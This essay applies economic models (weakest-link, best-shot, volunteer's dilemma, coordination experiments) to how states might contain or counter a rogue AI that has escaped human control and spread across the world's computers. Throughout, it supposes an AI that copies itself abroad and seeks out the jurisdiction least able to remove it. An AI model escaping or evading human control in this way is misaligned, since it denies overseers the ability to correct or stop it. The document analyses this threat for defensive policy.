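# Weakest-Link and Best-Shot Defence Against a Rogue AI

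## What do "weakest link" and "best shot" mean in defence against a rogue AI?

In economics, "weakest link" and "best shot" describe two ways separate efforts combine into one result. A weakest-link good is only as strong as the poorest contribution to it. A best-shot good needs just one sufficient contribution, and the others make no difference. Economists have used these ideas since the early 1980s to study flood defences, military alliances and disease control. They are also relevant to how a world of many governments might defend itself against a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended.

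Suppose such a system has copied itself onto computers in many countries, and the world has eleven independent states instead of ten, each with a government that decides what happens on its own territory. The eleventh state is one more place where the authorities may be too weak, too slow or unwilling to clear the AI out of the data centres. It is also one more place where somebody may find a way to stop the AI everywhere. The extra state therefore makes defence harder if every state has to succeed, and easier if one success is enough.

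### Containment and countermeasures

The definition of a rogue AI used here comes from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. A rogue AI is a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so it includes a software agent that briefly exceeds its permissions. The paper considers only extreme cases, where the AI has spread around the globe or soon will, and where it threatens human well-being on a vast scale and the survival of the US government. The number of states matters in these cases, since an AI that never leaves one company's servers is a problem for one state.

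Defence at that end involves two tasks. Containment means keeping the AI from running or spreading on computers in a given territory, for example by cutting power to data centres or splitting a network into parts that cannot reach each other. A countermeasure is a tool or action that stops or disables the AI beyond the territory of the state that made or took it. Vermeer's RAND paper deals roughly with countermeasures in this sense. It leaves out local measures such as network segmentation and power cuts, and considers three options that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the whole internet; and specialised AI tools used against the rogue one. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably.

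### Three rules for adding up effort

Freedom from a rogue AI would be a public good, like national defence. Nobody can withhold such a good from anyone else, and one party's enjoyment does not use it up. In a commentary for Resources shortly after the Bali climate conference of December 2007, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, asked why people should pay for a public good if they benefit whether or not they pay. Relying on others to pay is called free riding, and if everybody does it, nobody provides the good. Governments get around this problem within their own countries, but there is no world government to do the same among states, of which Barrett counted 192 at the time.

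How bad the problem is depends on how the contributions combine, and for a long time economists took the answer for granted. They assumed that the amount of a public good was the plain sum of what everyone put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, objected that this was one possibility among many, and set two others beside it. Write x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ for the contributions of a community's n members, and X for the amount of the good that the community ends up with. The three rules are then:

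- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min xᵢ, the smallest single contribution
- Best shot: X = max xᵢ, the largest single contribution

Hirshleifer called such a rule a social composition function. Later economists mostly say aggregation technology, although there need be nothing technological about it.

Hirshleifer illustrated the minimum with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in at the lowest point and floods everybody, so the height of the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected. For the maximum, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* suggests a city with several walls, where only the highest matters because an army that cannot get over it stays outside.

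If three members contribute 3, 5 and 9, the sum is 17, the minimum 3 and the maximum 9. A fourth member who contributes 1 raises the sum to 18, lowers the minimum to 1 and leaves the maximum at 9. A fourth member who instead contributes 12 raises the sum to 29 and the maximum to 12, and leaves the minimum at 3. Whatever the numbers, a new member can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum. The puzzle of the eleventh state is the same arithmetic with governments in place of islanders.

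Hirshleifer also said when to expect each rule. The minimum tends to apply where each member has a veto over the total, as with the links of a chain. The maximum tends to apply where one prize is overwhelmingly important to the community and anybody's effort could win it. A working countermeasure to a rogue AI would be such a prize.

The rules also differ in how much they tempt people to shirk. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, communities fall less far short of the right amount under the weakest-link rule and further short under the best-shot rule. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, illustrates the weakest-link result with a small game from a later Hirshleifer textbook. Two people can each pay 1, and each receives a benefit of 2, but only if both pay. Someone who holds back while the other pays saves 1 but forfeits 2, so free riding gains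 them nothing. Both paying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Neither paying is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose 1 for nothing, so each person has reason to pay only if they are confident enough that the other will.

In the best-shot case, with the same numbers, a single payment of 1 is enough to give both players a benefit of 2. Whoever pays nets 1 and whoever waits gets the full 2, so each would prefer that the other pay. If the price rises from 1 to 3, neither will pay, because each would get back only 2, even though their combined benefit would be 4.

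### Walls inside the island

Brooks found a flaw in the dyke example. Nothing on Anarchia prevents an islander from building a wall all the way round his own land. Suppose the island is a square and two people own half each. Each half has a coast two side-lengths long (one full side and two half sides). An owner who distrusts his neighbour can add a wall one side-length long down the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. He then builds three side-lengths of wall instead of two. If the neighbour also wants protection, he needs to wall only his two lengths of coast, because the middle wall is already there. Separate defence takes five lengths of wall and a shared sea wall takes four, so cooperation in this example saves a fifth of the wall, but neither owner depends on it to stay dry.

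The counterpart of an inner wall against a rogue AI would be a state cutting its own networks off from the world and keeping them clean. The state would then have fairly little to fear from an AI still running in a neighbouring country, provided that the AI could do harm only through the network. In the extreme case that Vermeer describes, the AI could also do harm in other ways, because it can act in the physical world and keep going without human maintainers. So the weakest-link rule applies to a rogue AI only to the extent that no inner wall is good enough. Economics cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on the AI and on networks.

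The pure minimum is one end of a range. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between, where the smallest matters most but the others still count. Economists call these weaker-link goods, and they call goods better-shot when the largest contribution matters most but is not the only one that counts. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes both kinds as common between states, with examples that include dyke building and computer viruses.

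The computer virus is the closest analogue to a rogue AI in this literature, and it shows why the choice between the strict weakest-link rule and the softer one matters. An ordinary virus that survives on a few neglected machines does much less harm than one that has spread everywhere, so each country that cleans up does some good. If a rogue AI could rebuild itself from a few machines, partial success would be worth little, and the strict rule, under which the weakest defence sets the level of protection for everyone, would be closer to the truth.

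### From islanders to states

Barrett sorted global public goods in a similar way in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes the result as a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Barrett calls the best-shot end "single best effort", and the leading example is an asteroid on course for the Earth, which one capable country could deflect for everyone. Eradicating a disease such as smallpox is at the weakest-link end, because the disease can spread again from the last place that harbours it. Aggregate efforts such as slowing climate change fall in the middle, because most countries must act, but Anomaly remarks that Monaco and Montenegro could stay out without making a noticeable difference.

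Barrett was optimistic about asteroid defence, writing in the commentary for Resources that the incentive to act would be so strong that only technical feasibility could stand in the way, and that a single country would find it worthwhile to do the whole job. This seems to conflict with Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods suffer most from free riding, and with Anomaly's expectation that leaders will hold back in the hope that another capable country will pay. The views differ because Barrett has in mind a good worth more to one country than its entire cost, like the payment of 1 for a benefit of 2 in the game above. Some country will then act, though countries may disagree about which one should. If the cost exceeds what any one country would gain, nobody may act. The benefit of stopping a rogue AI that threatened human survival would be as large as possible, but the cost could be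 of the same order. For example, a state that set off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics would also wreck much of its own economy.

Defence economists took up the rules early. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a statistical test to tell a best-shot alliance from a weakest-link one. They applied it to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente before the First World War, and to NATO and the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War. They needed a test because two alliances may both exist for defence yet follow different rules. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, extended the approach to counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and stressed how much the right policy depends on the rule.

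*Global Public Goods* (Sandler, 2023), a set of slides that the same economist prepared for the United Nations, lists keeping a global network working and intact as a weakest-link good, and diverting a comet and "eliminating a rogue country" as best-shot goods. Defence against a rogue AI could fit both categories, since a hostile program spread across the world's computers resembles examples from each. The slides also include threshold goods, which yield nothing until contributions pass a set level, such as an early-warning system for tsunamis. They show that remedies can conflict, because weakest-link goods do better when incomes are more equal across countries, while best-shot goods do better when incomes are less equal, as a very rich country is more likely to have both the means and the motive to act alone.

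Unlike the sea, a rogue AI could look for the weakest point in a defence, which makes the weakest-link case harsher than the dykes suggest. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* mentions Hirshleifer's island alongside power grids, pipelines and computer networks, systems where an attacker can choose which component to hit and the loss of any one may bring down the whole. An AI able to compare countries could likewise settle where the authorities were least likely to remove it.

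### The rules applied to AI

The idea of public goods reached AI policy some time ago, mostly in statements that call AI safety a global public good without saying how different parties' contributions combine. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (March 2025), matches parts of AI safety to three rules for combining them. It classes shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, since developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are classed as a weakest link, because unsafe development in any one jurisdiction could endanger the rest. The paper's "single best-shot" goods are breakthroughs such as better methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified.

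Even Blomquist and colleagues' best-shot example is not purely best-shot, because a new proof method protects nobody until developers use it. They therefore ask for worldwide distribution as well as concentrated research. They discuss how to make AI systems safe and do not apply the rules to stopping one that is already loose. Applying the rules to that case is an inference from the economics of public goods.

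### The two arguments

The inference needs one adjustment because dykes vary in height, whereas a state either clears the AI from its territory or fails to, and either has a working countermeasure or has none. Varian made a similar adjustment for computer systems by letting the combined effort determine the probability that the system works. A simpler version gives each state a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The minimum score is then 1 only if every state succeeds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one state does.

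Let n be the number of states, p the chance that one state succeeds in containing the rogue AI within its own borders, and r the chance that one state produces a working countermeasure. Using the same p and r for every state is a simplification, because real states differ enormously in both respects.

The weakest-link argument concludes that more states make the world less safe:

1. A rogue AI that keeps running in even one state remains a danger to all of them.
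2. No state can contain the AI on another's territory, so each must do it at home.
3. Every state has some chance of failing (p is below 1), and success in the others does not guarantee success in a newcomer.
4. A further state leaves the chances of the existing ones unchanged.
5. Therefore each further state lowers the chance that every state contains the AI, and with it the chance that the world is rid of the danger.

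The best-shot argument concludes the opposite:

1. A single state could make and use a countermeasure that stops the AI everywhere.
2. Once one state has done so, no other state needs to do anything.
3. Every state has some chance of succeeding (r is above 0), and a newcomer may succeed even where all the others have failed.
4. One state's attempt does not spoil the attempts of others, and does no damage that outweighs the benefit.
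5. Therefore each further state raises the chance that somebody stops the AI for everyone.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. The third premise in each is easy to accept too quickly. If all governments rely on the same detection software and the AI can evade it, they fail together, which economists and engineers call a common-cause failure. Adding an eleventh government with the same software then makes no difference. The fourth premise of the weakest-link argument depends on where the extra state comes from. If a country splits in two, the same computers are now under two governments, each perhaps weaker than the old one, so p may change.

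The conclusions also don't contradict each other, because p and r measure different abilities. A world that goes from ten states to eleven can become worse at containing a rogue AI everywhere and better at producing something that stops it. Which change matters more depends on whether a countermeasure would make containment in every state unnecessary or would itself have to be used in every state.

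## If every state must contain a rogue AI, do more states make defence weaker?

If each state has a probability p of containing the AI, independently of the others, the chance that all n states contain it is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 0.90 for 10 states, 0.61 for 50 and 0.14 for 193, the number of United Nations members. Adding one state to ten lowers the chance only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.895, but with 193 states, at least one would probably fail to contain the AI.

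If each of 193 states has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, about two will fail on average, so it is unlikely that none will. For the chance that all 193 succeed to return to 0.90, each state's chance of success, p, must be about 0.9995, or roughly one failure in 1,800 attempts. Common-cause failures would raise the chance that every state succeeds back towards p.

Real states also differ in their chances of containing a rogue AI. The world's chance is the product of the states' chances, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. If 192 states each have a 0.9999 chance of success and the last has a 0.5 chance, the world's chance is 0.49. Making the first 192 states perfect would raise it only to 0.50.

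### The same world in smaller pieces

The calculation holds p constant as n grows, but there is good reason to doubt that it would stay constant. Dividing the world into 193 states instead of ten doesn't add any data centres or computers, so each government has fewer of them to watch.

Suppose a single world authority would have a 0.90 chance of clearing the AI from every computer on Earth, and its territory is then divided into ten equal parts, with the same inspectors using the same tools on the same machines. If the risk of missing the AI is in proportion to territory, each part has a chance of 0.90 to the power of one tenth, or about 0.9895. Multiplying the ten chances gives 0.90, the same as for the single authority. With 193 parts, each has a chance of about 0.9995, which is so high only because each part is so small. The product stays at 0.90 however many parts there are, so the borders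 make no difference.

The case against more states therefore requires each government to add some risk, regardless of how much territory it has. Let s be the chance that a government does not fail for reasons of its own, and q the chance that the inspectors miss nothing anywhere. With n states, the chance that defence succeeds worldwide is then q × sⁿ. If q = 0.90 and s = 0.999, that is about 0.90 for one authority, 0.89 for ten and 0.74 for 193. If s = 0.99, the figure for 193 states is 0.13. So the case depends heavily on how far s is below 1.

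### What each extra government adds

One reason to think that more states make defence weaker is that some decisions cover a whole territory at once. A government may refuse to cut the power to data centres that its economy depends on, or it may hope to use the AI for its own ends. The government of a small country is no less likely to do either. With 193 governments instead of a single world authority, there are therefore 193 chances for such a failure instead of one.

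Another problem is capacity. Every government needs some specialists, some monitoring equipment and the legal power to enter a data centre, and a small state has to pay for these out of a small budget. Brooks's divided island gives an idea of how such costs grow. Separate walls total five side-lengths for two owners and six for four owners with a quarter each. For a hundred owners with plots in a ten-by-ten grid, the total is 22, more than five times the four side-lengths of a shared sea wall. States that each tried to police their own network borders would face a similar rise in total costs.

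Division looks less bad when measured by the share of territory left open to the AI. If s = 0.99 and we ignore every other risk, one world government has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the whole planet open. With 193 governments, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one territory stays open, but on average only 1 per cent of territories do. Division therefore leaves the expected share of open territory unchanged, while replacing a small chance of total failure with a large chance of a small failure. That is a terrible exchange under the strict weakest-link rule, but it could be a sensible one under the softer weaker-link rule.

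The chance of containment also depends on how freely the AI can choose where to go. If it made a single attempt to survive, in a state picked at random, its chance of success would be 1 − p however many equally capable states there were. If it tried in every state at once, the world's chance of containing it would be pⁿ. If it made one attempt but could tell which government was weakest, the chance of containing it would equal that government's p. Adding another state could then lower the chance of containment but not raise it.

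Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) models a fight of this kind, in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to break through on only one. In the model, the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage on each. Sometimes the defender does best to give up without spending anything. This result depends on an attacker who can choose where to concentrate. Because a single defender controls all the fronts, quarrels or confusion between governments play no part in it.

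### How much effort each state chooses

So far p has been a fixed number, but governments decide how much to spend on containment, and their decisions depend on what they expect from each other. Varian worked this out for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Let xᵢ be the effort of state i, cᵢ the cost of each unit of effort and vᵢ what a successful defence is worth to that state. F is the combined effort, here the smallest xᵢ. P(F) is the probability that the defence holds, and it rises with F by smaller and smaller steps. The payoff of state i is then

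vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

For example, let P(F) = 1 − e⁻ᶠ, so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. A state acting alone would add effort until the marginal cost equalled the marginal benefit, which happens when the chance of failure is cᵢ/vᵢ. If one state values a successful defence at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort, then alone it would choose an effort of 4.6 and reach a reliability of 0.99. A second state, for which the ratio is only 10, would choose 2.3 and reach 0.90.

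When the two states defend together, only the smaller effort counts, so neither gains by exceeding the other's. The first state's best reply is to match the second's effort up to 4.6, and the second's is to match the first's up to 2.3. The reaction functions are f₁(x₂) = min(x₂, 4.6) and f₂(x₁) = min(x₁, 2.3). Any common level of effort from 0 to 2.3 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both states prefer the top of this range, and Varian takes it to be the likely outcome. Reliability is then 0.90, which is what the state with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost would have chosen by itself.

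The effect of adding states depends on how alike they are. A hundred identical states, each with a ratio of 100, reach 0.99, just as one would. A world planner could do no better, because the total cost and total benefit are both a hundred times those of a single state, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

When states differ, adding more of them does weaken defence. If a successful defence is worth 1 to each state, the state with the highest cost determines the outcome, whereas the best level of defence for the group depends on the average cost. A larger group is more likely to include a very poor performer, so Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of participants rises.

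How much reliability falls as the group grows depends on how widely states' costs vary. Suppose each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.10. The highest cost will average 0.067 in a group of two, 0.091 in a group of ten, and just under 0.10 in a group of 193. Expected reliability falls from 0.93 to 0.91 to 0.90, while the level that would be best for everyone stays at about 0.95. Most of the decline comes with the first few members, because no state's cost exceeds 0.10. But suppose one state in a hundred finds containment more expensive than it is worth. Such a state does nothing, and everybody's protection falls to zero. The chance that a group of n contains no such state is 0.99ⁿ, which is the calculation this section began with, applied to states that are unwilling to contain the AI instead of states that fail by chance.

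Identical states lose nothing here, even though pⁿ falls steeply, because Varian's model applies chance once, to the whole system, after the states' efforts have been combined. In pⁿ, chance applies to each state separately. This also weakens the incentive to try, because one state's effort is wasted whenever any other state fails. If each state has its own probability of success, 1 − e⁻ˣ, and all of them must succeed, a single state with a ratio of 100 would again reach 0.99. Ten such states, in their best equilibrium, would each reach slightly under 0.99, for a joint chance of 0.89. With 193 states, there is no equilibrium in which any state makes an effort unless the ratio is above about 520. The ratio might well be higher than that for a threat to human survival. It might not be for a rogue AI that looked like a costly nuisance, and each government could then reasonably decide that its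 own contribution was pointless.

Doubt about other governments has a similar effect. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, begin with the example of two countries that want to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them in the less guarded country. Each country knows its own costs but can only guess at the other's. Even countries that look identical to an outsider do too little, because each knows the other may have high costs and therefore make little effort.

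In their worked example, the expected level of protection is 1 minus n times the average cost, as long as that is above zero, where n is the number of countries. If most countries have costs close to zero, a few have high ones and the average is 0.05, expected protection is 0.90 with two countries, 0.50 with ten and zero with twenty. If the countries told each other their exact costs, the same assumptions would give about 0.90, 0.66 and 0.49. Sharing this information would therefore remove the part of the decline caused by uncertainty about other countries' costs, but not the part caused by the high-cost countries themselves.

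However, the talk has to be specific. Barbieri and Malueg show that countries will not be honest if they can say only whether their situation is favourable or unfavourable, because each gains by sounding readier than it is, which leads the other to contribute more. Governments that need to protect their intelligence sources would often be able to make only vague statements like these.

### Experiments with the weakest-link game

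Even if the states are identical and keep no secrets, there is still a range of equilibria, including the one in which nobody makes an effort. Hirshleifer and Varian both expected people to find the best equilibrium, and Varian's model supports this if the players act in turn. The first player knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's own limit, so it picks the highest level that both are willing to reach. It is less clear what people do if they must choose at the same time.

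*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic test, and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the experimenters then announced the lowest choice in the group. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7, and 70 cents if they all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

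Every player could see that the best outcome was for everyone to choose 7, and nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when the others chose 7. Even so, first-round choices were widely scattered, and from the fourth round on the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1.

To check whether the students had misunderstood the game, the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. The share of players choosing 7 was 84 per cent at first and rose to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the same players returned to the lowest effort within five rounds. They seem to have understood the game but mistrusted the group.

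Pairs did far better. With the same payoffs and the same partner throughout, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. So having few players does not seem to be enough by itself to produce high effort. In a lasting pair, a player can also accept low payoffs for a round or two to show the other what to do.

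Later experimenters repeated the game with other group sizes. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, pooled the results as they stood in the fifth round:

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Groups whose lowest choice was 7 | Groups whose lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
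| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The samples in the lower rows are small, but the downward trend is clear, and most of the fall comes between two and six players.

Comparing only the highest and lowest choices suggests why. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains a player 60 cents if all the others choose 7, and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. It is a good bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player must believe that the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, the player must believe that each of them is at least 95 per cent likely to do so. So pⁿ applies here too, through the players' beliefs about each other, although the game itself involves no chance.

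### Groups that start small

Weber wanted to know how large organisations coordinate in real life when large laboratory groups apparently could not. One possibility is that the organisations started small. To test this, Weber had groups of 12 students at American universities play the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. Five control groups played with all 12 members from the beginning, and in every one the lowest choice fell to 1.

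In the other sessions only two people played for the first five or six rounds. New players then joined, nearly always one at a time and on a schedule that everybody knew, until all 12 were playing. In nine of these sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of the nine groups were still at 7 when they reached full size, which no group that started large had ever done. Three others were at 3, 4 and 5, and the remaining three had fallen to 1. In three further sessions the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds. All three groups were down to 1 by the time they had eight members.

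There were only nine sessions, and if each group counts as one observation, as it probably should because the members influence each other, the advantage over the control groups is only suggestive (a p-value of about 0.1). Even slow growth was risky. The lowest choice in a growing group fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came in a round when somebody had just joined. One group came to expect the lowest choice to fall by 1 with each newcomer, and some members began lowering their effort in advance. In a companion experiment, Weber let student managers decide how fast to add people to their groups. All four managers went too fast at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

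This implies that the number of states matters less than how they came together and what they know about each other. An eleventh state that joins ten with a visible record of keeping their networks clean is in a much better position than one of eleven states that know nothing about each other. Weber adds that the results don't show how to fix a group that is already large and doing badly. The world's 193 governments, which have no shared practice of containing a rogue AI, are closer to that position.

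### From students to states

The students faced an unusually easy version of the problem, with identical payoffs, effort that always worked, and no opponent looking for the weakest player. Their groups failed anyway, so a weakest-link defence can fail without incompetence or bad will. The experiments don't show how often governments would fail in the same way, and governments have some advantages that the students lacked.

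Governments can talk to each other, which helps, but Weber cites two experiments in which large groups still had trouble coordinating when players could communicate. A government is also a team, not an individual, and *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, a large experimental study, found that teams coordinate better than individuals. That result may not apply to a cabinet, which, unlike a team of students, has ministries, courts and an election to think about.

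The stakes probably matter more. In the original game, the reward for a unit of common effort was only twice its cost. If it were 100 times the cost, a player would do well to choose 7 even with a 1 in 100 chance that everyone else did. In a group of 15, each of the others would then need to be only 72 per cent likely to cooperate. The higher reward would help much less for a state facing 192 others, which would still have to believe each one was nearly 98 per cent likely to cooperate.

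Experimenters have also found rules that help large groups coordinate. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let players cut their links to others, and groups of 24 then reached the maximum effort and stayed there. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave groups and let groups merge. In most of their experimental communities, large and efficient groups grew around a few members who set a high standard early on. In both experiments, players could separate from a partner who did too little. The counterpart for states is the inner wall, which works only against an AI confined to the network.

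In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) propose a different remedy, in which each player makes a binding promise to match the lowest effort among the others. The promise is safe because nobody who makes it can end up doing more than the rest, and if everyone makes it, everyone can reach the highest level of effort. They have in mind investments of money, which a computer program can hold on deposit and release automatically. Clean data centres are harder to handle this way, and a government that promised to match its neighbours would first need a reliable way to see what they were doing.

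Slow growth from a small core would be harder for states than it was for the players in Weber's sessions. The first two players earned the full reward for cooperating long before the other ten joined, but two states that cleared their own territory would still be exposed to any rogue AI running in the other 191. They could show newcomers that they kept their word, but not yet that keeping it had made anyone safer.

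## If one state can stop it for everyone, do more states improve the odds?

A working countermeasure would protect every state, including those that had failed to clear the AI from their own territory, so one success is enough. If each state has a probability r of producing one, independently of the others, the chance that all n states fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

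1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.1, the chance that at least one state succeeds is 0.10 for one state, 0.41 for five and 0.88 for twenty. Each additional state adds less than the one before, because its attempt matters only if all the others fail. An eleventh state raises the chance from 0.65 to 0.69, and a twenty-first from 0.88 to 0.89.

Having many states can make up for each one being weak, but only to a point. If r is 0.01, the chance that at least one of 193 states succeeds is 0.86. If r is 0.001, that chance falls to 0.18.

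When states differ in ability, the world's chance of success is at least as high as that of its most capable state. Suppose one state has a 0.5 chance of producing a countermeasure and the other 192 have a chance of 0.0001 each. Together, the 192 weaker states raise the world's chance by about 0.01, to 0.51.

### One research effort, many governments

The formula counts each new state as a full attempt. That would be right if the state brought its own scientists, computers and money. But if it formed when a larger country split up, two governments would divide the same people between them, and each attempt would be smaller.

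Suppose the world has a fixed amount of research effort, E, and a state that puts in x units of it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kx), where k measures how productive the effort is. A single authority with all the effort would fail with probability e^(−kE). If n states share the effort equally, each fails with probability e^(−kE/n), and multiplying these n probabilities together gives e^(−kE) again. The world's chance of success is therefore 1 − e^(−kE), however many states share the effort.

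For example, if a single authority would have a 0.90 chance of stopping the AI, ten states with a tenth of the effort each would have a 0.21 chance apiece, and the chance that at least one of them would succeed would still be 0.90. Dividing the effort doesn't change the odds, just as dividing a territory among equally good inspectors made no difference to containment.

Dividing the effort among more projects lowers the chance of success if a project has to reach a certain size before it is useful. Suppose the total effort is 100 units, and each project uses 5 of them to assemble a team and a secure laboratory before the real work starts. The chance that at least one project succeeds is then 0.89 with one project, 0.82 with five and 0.68 with ten. With twenty it is zero, because each project uses its whole share of the effort on getting started.

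Secrecy would make the odds worse. The calculation treats each team's work as an independent chance, but teams that read the same literature and hide their results from each other may repeat one another's failures. In the extreme case, ten teams try the same ideas in the same order and get no further than one team would alone, so the world's chance is 0.21 instead of 0.90.

Division can help if states try different methods. Vermeer's three options rely on quite different physical and technical facts, so one might work while another is hopeless. Suppose each method has a 50 per cent chance of being workable in principle, putting all 100 units into a workable method gives a 0.90 chance of success, and setting up a project takes no effort. A single authority that puts everything into one method has a 0.45 chance. Two states with half the effort each and different methods have a 0.57 chance,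 five with different methods have 0.64, and ten have 0.66. If all ten choose the same method, the chance falls to 0.45, because they all fail together if that method cannot work.

A single authority could also pay for ten methods, so the benefit comes from the variety of methods, not the number of states. The argument for independent states is that a single authority may wrongly dismiss a method and stop everyone from trying it, whereas a second government with its own budget and advisers can disagree. How much this helps depends on how differently the governments think. Ten governments that consult the same few experts may try fewer than ten methods.

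### The volunteer's dilemma

These calculations assume that every state tries. But a countermeasure costs money and may be dangerous to use, so each state has a reason to free ride. The economist Mancur Olson, whom *Let George Do It* quotes, concluded in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing the right amount of a collective good. Yet a good that needs only one contributor ought to suit large groups, since a single contribution can benefit any number of people.

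Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) modelled this tension as a simple game. Each of n players either acts, at a cost c, or waits. Everyone receives a benefit b, greater than c, if at least one player acts, and nothing otherwise. Diekmann linked the game to what the psychologists Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

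A state should wait if it expects another state to act, and act if it expects none to. With n states, there are n equilibria in which one state acts and the rest wait, but if the states are identical and cannot communicate, they have no way to choose which one acts. The remaining possibility is that every state acts with the same probability.

To find that equilibrium, let h be the probability that a state holds back. A state that acts receives b − c for certain. A state that waits receives b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, so on average it gets b(1 − hⁿ⁻¹). States will randomise only if the two choices are equally good:

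b − c = b(1 − hⁿ⁻¹)

This gives hⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and so h = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is hⁿ, which is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

| Number of states | Chance that a given state acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 193 | 1.2% | 9.9% |

As states are added, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10 per cent but never exceeds it. For a state to be undecided, the chance that all the others hold back must equal c/b, which is 10 per cent here, whatever the size of the group. Nobody acts only if the undecided state holds back too, which it does one time in ten in a pair but nearly always in a large group.

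Each state's expected payoff is therefore b − c, however many states there are. As Diekmann pointed out, a player could get the same by acting every time. In this equilibrium, then, the states gain nothing from needing only one volunteer.

Diekmann concluded that the question of what it is rational to do has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely. Governments can talk, and agreement is easier for them than in a weakest-link game because one reliable promise is enough. But they still have to agree on which state will make it, and each has a reason to claim it lacks the resources.

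### When another attempt is worth its cost

In Diekmann's game anyone who acts is sure to succeed, whereas an attempt to build a countermeasure might fail. Suppose an attempt costs c and works with probability r. It makes a difference only if it works and every other state's attempt fails, so a state gains by trying only if

r × (chance that all the others fail) × b ≥ c

As more states try, the chance that they all fail eventually drops below c/(rb). At that point, another attempt is no longer worth its cost to the state that would make it.

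With r = 0.1 and a cost of one hundredth of the benefit, that limit is 0.1. If there are 22 states or fewer, they all try, and the world's chance of success rises with their number as in the simple formula, reaching 0.90 at 22. If there are more than 22 and they randomise as before, each tries less often, and the world's chance stays between 0.90 and 0.91 however many there are. Under the simple formula, success would be almost certain with 193 states.

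So more states help until their combined chance of success is high enough that each would leave the matter to the rest. That level depends on the cost and the benefit, not on the number of states, and it is well below what would be best for the world. If all 193 states receive the benefit, they would do best by making 72 attempts between them, which would raise the chance of success to 0.9995.

### Experiments with best-shot games

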